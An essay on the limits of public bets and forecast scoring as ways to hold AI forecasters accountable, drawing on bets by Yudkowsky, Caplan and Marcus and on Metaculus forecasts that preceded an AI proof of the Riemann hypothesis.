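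An outside scorekeeper doesn't always help. The AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts, but somebody still has to choose what to include. Its only hit comes from a bet about the Mathematical Olympiad, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at more than 16% and Paul Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky was closer and deserves credit. But someone who gives an event a 16% chance expects it not to happen, and a ledger that records only "hit" makes it look as if he expected the gold medal.

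### Arguments over wording

Bettors have to turn a large disagreement into a narrow question, and the answer to that question may not settle the disagreement. Before AI shares fell in late 2026, a forum user called Remmelt bet another, Marcus (not Gary Marcus), that the AI market would crash by the end of the year. Remmelt stood to win $25,000 or lose $5,000. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defined a crash as any two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue falling below $8.5 billion.

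Chip shares then fell by a quarter in two months, but Remmelt is still almost certain to lose, because the companies' revenues are nowhere near the levels he needs to win. In a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he had already cut his estimate of his chance of winning to about one in eight, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. The two men had considered using investment figures instead of revenue, but each saw ways a single large deal could distort them.

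Sometimes a bet's deadline decides who wins. Caplan once bet that no major member would officially leave the European Union by January 1, 2020. Britain left on January 31. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, thought Caplan deserved to win because the real argument had been over whether the union was about to collapse, and it wasn't. But if Britain had left five weeks earlier, Caplan would have lost despite being just as right on that question.

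Disputes over wording also affect what people forecast. A reader discussing a forecasting contest on Astral Codex Ten said his estimate for a question about an AI-created song could be anything from 5% to 80%, depending on how much human help the judges allowed. Marcus and Brundage had a similar difficulty with the task of turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Litt objected to the structure of the original version, and Marcus and Brundage softened it so that an AI would have to succeed on 20 papers out of 20, but only on papers that build on mathematics already in existing libraries. They left the final decision to judges with broad discretion.

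Freddie deBoer has offered Alexander a bet that every statement on a list describing a normal American economy will still be true in about three years. The bet is riskier than it sounds, because even ten independent statements that are each 95% likely have only a 60% chance of all being true. One trader commenting on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* thought an ordinary recession was more likely than AI to make a statement on deBoer's list false. If a recession did so, deBoer would lose the bet without having been wrong about AI.

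### Who bets, and for how long?

Some of the most confident people don't take part. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) describes how Elon Musk said in 2022 that AGI might arrive before 2029, and Marcus offered to bet that it wouldn't. Musk never accepted. The sums could hardly have worried him, and he had little to gain because investors were backing his companies anyway. Marcus deserves some credit for having at least two bets outstanding, although only eight people had forecast the result of the second, about robotaxis, on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025).

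People who bet can choose convenient opponents. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted Barnett's, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. After the twentieth win, Caplan argued on Econlib that such a long run almost certainly showed superior judgment. Another Econlib writer was impressed but noted that some of the bets were against people who had predicted something unusual, and would have expected Caplan to win about 16 of the 20 just by taking the more reasonable side. A record like that is good evidence of someone's judgment about ordinary politics and economics, but not about AI, which Caplan soon misjudged.

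Long bets also tie up money. Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of winning an even bet of $500. She expects to make $100, a return of 20%. That is excellent over one year, but over 20 years it is only about 0.9% a year, and she would earn more in a savings account. Caplan and Holden Karnofsky can't be betting mainly for the money in their bet, which runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if gross world product in any year is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, and otherwise he pays $1,000 (Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

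Nobody can collect on a correct prediction that AI will kill everyone, so when Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on it in 2017, Caplan paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Paying first makes the bet possible, but winning it wouldn't help Yudkowsky's reputation, because nobody would be left to credit him.

Hardly anyone looks at the scores, either. OpenAI's announcement of its October 2026 mathematics results had 15.2 million views when Marcus (2026) reproduced it in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. Only 17 people contributed to the Metaculus forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium problem. If readers don't know that a forecaster's score is poor, it can't offset whatever they already reward or punish.

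### When the forecasters are wrong together

A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived, Metaculus forecast one for 2035. Mowshowitz reproduced the site's chart from just before the announcement. As late as July 2026, the forecast was in the 2040s. In November 2025 it was December 2059, according to the similar questions listed with isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020).

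These numbers, which look absurd now, are a poor sample of what people believed. The 2059 forecast had only 21 contributors, and Mowshowitz warns that many people enter a number and don't return to update it. He thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though not nearly as early as 2026. At a dinner the night before the news, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more.

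Levent Alpöge's own timeline for the proof runs from October 6 to November 16, four days before the public learned of it. Forecasters in July couldn't have known about ideas that came in October. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* told readers that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. But in the last few days before the proof became public, some people at Anthropic presumably had knowledge that the public forecast didn't reflect. Hanson's markets are supposed to draw out such knowledge by paying for it, but Metaculus pays nothing for most questions, and a company can forbid its staff to trade.

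A larger group had done better on a related question: in an older forecast, 182 people gave a 58% chance that somebody would solve another Millennium problem before 2028 (Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*). In November 2025, the same site's median date for the next solution was September 2031, based on 61 people's forecasts. Traders in a market with enough money would profit by closing a gap like that, but inconsistent answers can remain for years on a site where each question attracts its own small group.

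Markets can still misprice events when traders bet real money. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, the market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought that the old price had been too low, that the jump was an overreaction, and that the prices for later years made no sense.

AI could make scoring much easier, since a model can forecast thousands of questions and has no career at stake. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander expected AI systems to match the best human forecasters within about six months. Readers could then compare any pundit's forecast with a neutral one. But a model can be as confident as a pundit. Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.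 It later acknowledged that it should have considered why someone was asking.

### Does scoring change what people say?

The best-known attempt to hold forecasters accountable for their predictions is a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA paid five teams to give probabilities for world events and graded them with the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, a team of thousands of volunteers led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The top 2% of its volunteers became the first superforecasters, and most of them continued to forecast well the following year, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

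Some of the volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour's training in reasoning about probability, which improved their scores by roughly a tenth. So people can learn to forecast better. But everyone in the tournament was scored, so the comparison can't show what they would have predicted without scoring.

In a more relevant laboratory study from 1987, Tetlock and Jae Il Kim asked people to predict how strangers had answered a personality questionnaire. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgments predicted more accurately and were less overconfident. However, they were explaining themselves to an interviewer, not building a public score. In 2019 Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people's political opinions more moderate. That may be healthy in politics, but more moderate opinions aren't necessarily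 more accurate. The 2022 tournament also rewarded accuracy, yet its participants still greatly underestimated AI progress.

In AI, the clearest case of someone learning from a score is that of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks from paid forecasters, who expected a score of about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The result was about 50%, which surprised Steinhardt too. He then published his own forecasts for 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that he slightly overestimated the mathematics score and underestimated one for general knowledge, so his errors were no longer all in the same direction. He could have learned of the first mistake from the news, but having a number on record made it hard to forget or explain away, despite hindsight bias.

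Scoring can also make forecasters vaguer, because no scoring rule can grade someone who stops giving dates. Ed Zitron may have become vaguer because his dated predictions failed. Audiences could counter this only by thinking less of forecasters who won't be specific.

Scores also miss the tone of a forecaster's comments. When Litt reviewed what he had written about AI, he found that most of his statements had been cautious. His misjudgment had been "more apparent in the mood of my comments than their content", as quoted by Marginal Revolution. A bet could settle whether he had the right date for an *Annals* paper, but not whether a reader who scrolled past his jokes in March 2025 would have come away thinking that AI would never do serious mathematics.
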